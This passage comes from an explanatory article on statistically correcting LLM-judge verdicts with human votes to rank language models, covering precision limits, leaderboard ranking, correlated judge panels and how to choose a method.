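A better version of the method multiplies both of the judge's win rates by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding and subtracting them. A weight of 0 ignores the judge. Here the best weight is about 0.58, which makes the corrected figure 45.4% and raises its precision to that of about 765 human votes. The 95% margin of error is then 3.5 points, small enough to show that B is ahead. With the 500 votes alone, the margin would be 4.4 points, too large to show that A's 46% differs from an even split.

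### The limit on what a judge can add

Dorner and colleagues worked out how far this can go. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human votes. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of the human votes by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is about 0.36, so 500 votes can never be worth more than about 785. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better with the same randomly sampled votes and two-way verdicts.

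If people and the judge each choose A about half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. This gives the following limits:

| Agreement rate | Most that 500 human votes can be worth |
|---|---|
| 67% | 565 votes |
| 79% | 753 votes |
| 85% | 980 votes |
| 90% | 1,389 votes |
| 95% | 2,632 votes |

The judge would add almost nothing at the 67% agreement seen in DSArena, but could nearly double the value of the votes at the 85% from MT-Bench. In ordinary chat, a judge probably can't match individual votes at the rates in the last two rows, because people disagree with one another too often.

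The main theorem in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* puts the limit at a factor of two whenever the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's score. This condition makes most sense for tests with right answers, where both numbers measure ability. In a chat test, the model's score is a win rate, which depends on its opponents. But when Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, it was also below two for all six models.

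A judge that gave probabilities instead of a firm choice did somewhat better in the paper's tests. The factor can exceed two when judging an answer is much easier than writing one, or when the models under test are much weaker than the judge.

### What the correction requires

The comparisons that people label have to be a random sample of all the comparisons. If people vote only on short answers, the correction removes the judge's bias on short answers and may make the result worse for long ones.

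The judge's bias can also differ between the models it ranks, so each new model needs its own human votes. This removes much of the convenience of a language-model judge, which can otherwise score a new version within hours.

Another method tries to avoid this by reusing the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into its estimate how often a judge correctly approves good answers and wrongly approves bad ones, and can allow for these rates differing between kinds of answers. The basic idea works in the running example too. If the judge picks A in 90% of the cases where people prefer A and in 30% of the others, A's true win rate x satisfies

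0.90x + 0.30(1 − x) = 0.57, which gives x = 0.45

But the result is sensitive to those rates. If the 30% were really 20% for this pair of models, the same verdicts would imply that people prefer A 53% of the time, and the order would change.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for a known bias such as length made rankings worse where longer answers really were better. On a set of prompts with seven answers each, the share of the top two answers correctly identified fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after the correction. The reference ranking came from GPT-4, which tends to favor detailed answers, so people might not have agreed that the rankings got worse. A correction based on human votes avoids this problem because it measures the total bias, whatever its cause.

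### Correcting a whole leaderboard

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) used the correction to combine a few human comparisons with many by a judge and give each model a range of possible ranks. These ranges can be very wide when votes are scarce. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that in October 2026 the leading model on Arena's maths leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

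Their method, PP-Rank, applies the correction to Bradley–Terry scores. It uses the same reweighting as Arena to handle uneven sampling, even when a site changes the mix of pairs as votes come in. It also weights the judge separately for each pair of models. If the judge predicts votes well for two small models but poorly for two leading ones, its verdicts get a high weight for the first pair and a low weight for the second.

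Sargent and colleagues proved that, with enough data, adding the judge to human votes never makes the scores less precise overall. A site can use any extra precision to narrow its margins of error or to show expensive models less often. In simulations, this cut the cost of an equally precise ranking by up to 53%.

They also proved that human votes must keep being collected. If the chance of showing people a certain pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual pace unless the judge predicts every vote perfectly. That is impossible when two people can disagree about the same answers.

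### Several judges instead of one

Combining judges from different companies is a common way to reduce bias, since one judge's preference for its own answers shouldn't affect the others. It helps less than the number of judges suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case in the whole test. The task was to label texts, for example as contradictory, so the figure for chat may differ.

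Han and Kim found a similar pattern on Arena's battles. When their three cheapest judges all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of those voters may have made odd choices that any sensible judge would disagree with. In an analysis that Han and Kim cite, Arena's team had 12 models judge 1,460 battles from 2026. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

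Developers often check a result by repeating it with another company's judge. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human favourite, and only half of these conclusions were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 shared eight of them, of which seven were right. But Haiku alone was right on 22 of the 23 pairs. Requiring Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to agree with Haiku changed nothing, because both made the same single mistake. Without human votes, a developer can't tell whether a second judge is removing the first one's mistakes or sharing them, or whether it would be more accurate alone.

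### Giving better judges more weight

A simple majority vote counts good and bad judges equally. Qian and colleagues estimated each judge's noise level from the verdicts alone. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same model, but with a sensitivity for each judge instead of a noise level. In the paper's simulations, treating all judges as equal gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true score less than 95% of the time. More data made this worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong scores. With a sensitivity for each judge, the intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time.

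As with Qian and colleagues' method, a lone expert can still lose out to a mistaken majority.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a coding question. One is correct but terse, and the other is polished but contains a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct answer, while two general judges strongly prefer the polished one. Pooling their verdicts gives the correct answer only 31% of the wins. Adjusting the judges' sensitivities doesn't help, because the expert's disagreement comes from different preferences, not lower sensitivity.

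The model adds a term for lasting disagreements between judges, so it can estimate the panel's overall ranking and the expert's ranking separately. In the coding example, the overall ranking still puts the buggy answer first, and using the expert's ranking instead requires knowing which judge is the expert.

### Choosing a method

A developer can choose between these methods in four steps:

1. Decide whose preferences the ranking should reflect. The correction moves a ranking towards whoever supplies the votes. If the judges were right about the 37 data-analysis reports, correcting them with users' votes would have made the ranking less accurate about correctness. For questions about medicine or statistics, the votes should come from people who can check the answers.
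2. Decide how small a difference matters. Sorting strong models from weak ones may need only a judge, while choosing between close rivals needs human votes on those two models.
3. Run a pilot. Have people and two or three candidate judges compare the same 200 randomly chosen pairs of answers. Then calculate each judge's errors separately for the cases where people preferred each model. With error rates like those in the example, 200 votes measure the bias to within about 6 points, enough to reveal a bias of 12 but not one of 3.
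4. Pick the judge that did best in the pilot, even if it isn't the most capable model. Norman and colleagues found that judges changed places considerably from one benchmark to another, so a good result elsewhere is weak evidence about a new task.

How much human checking to add depends on the purpose and on the cost of a mistake:

| Purpose | Cost of a mistake | Reasonable method |
|---|---|---|
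| Comparing versions during development | Low, since a later test can catch it | One judge on fixed prompts, with occasional human votes |
| Deciding whether a new version should replace the old one | Moderate | A judge corrected with a few hundred votes on those two versions |
| Publishing a ranking that others rely on | High | Human votes for every model, with a judge to narrow the margins |
| Choosing a model for medical or legal work | Very high | Experts who check the facts, and a separate test of whether answers are good enough |

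When developers use a judge to compare two versions of one model, the judge's bias may partly cancel, because the versions often write in a similar style. The bias doesn't cancel in this way when the change between versions affects style, for instance if new training makes answers longer.

Judge verdicts are cheap enough that their cost matters little. Zheng and colleagues paid people about a dollar per question. At that rate, 500 votes cost $500, and having a cheap judge compare all 10,500 pairs in both orders adds about $5, plus the cost of generating the answers. With 79% agreement, the combination gives the precision of about 765 human votes, which saves roughly $260. With 67% agreement, it saves at most about $60, and a developer may prefer to skip the judge and pay for 60 more votes.
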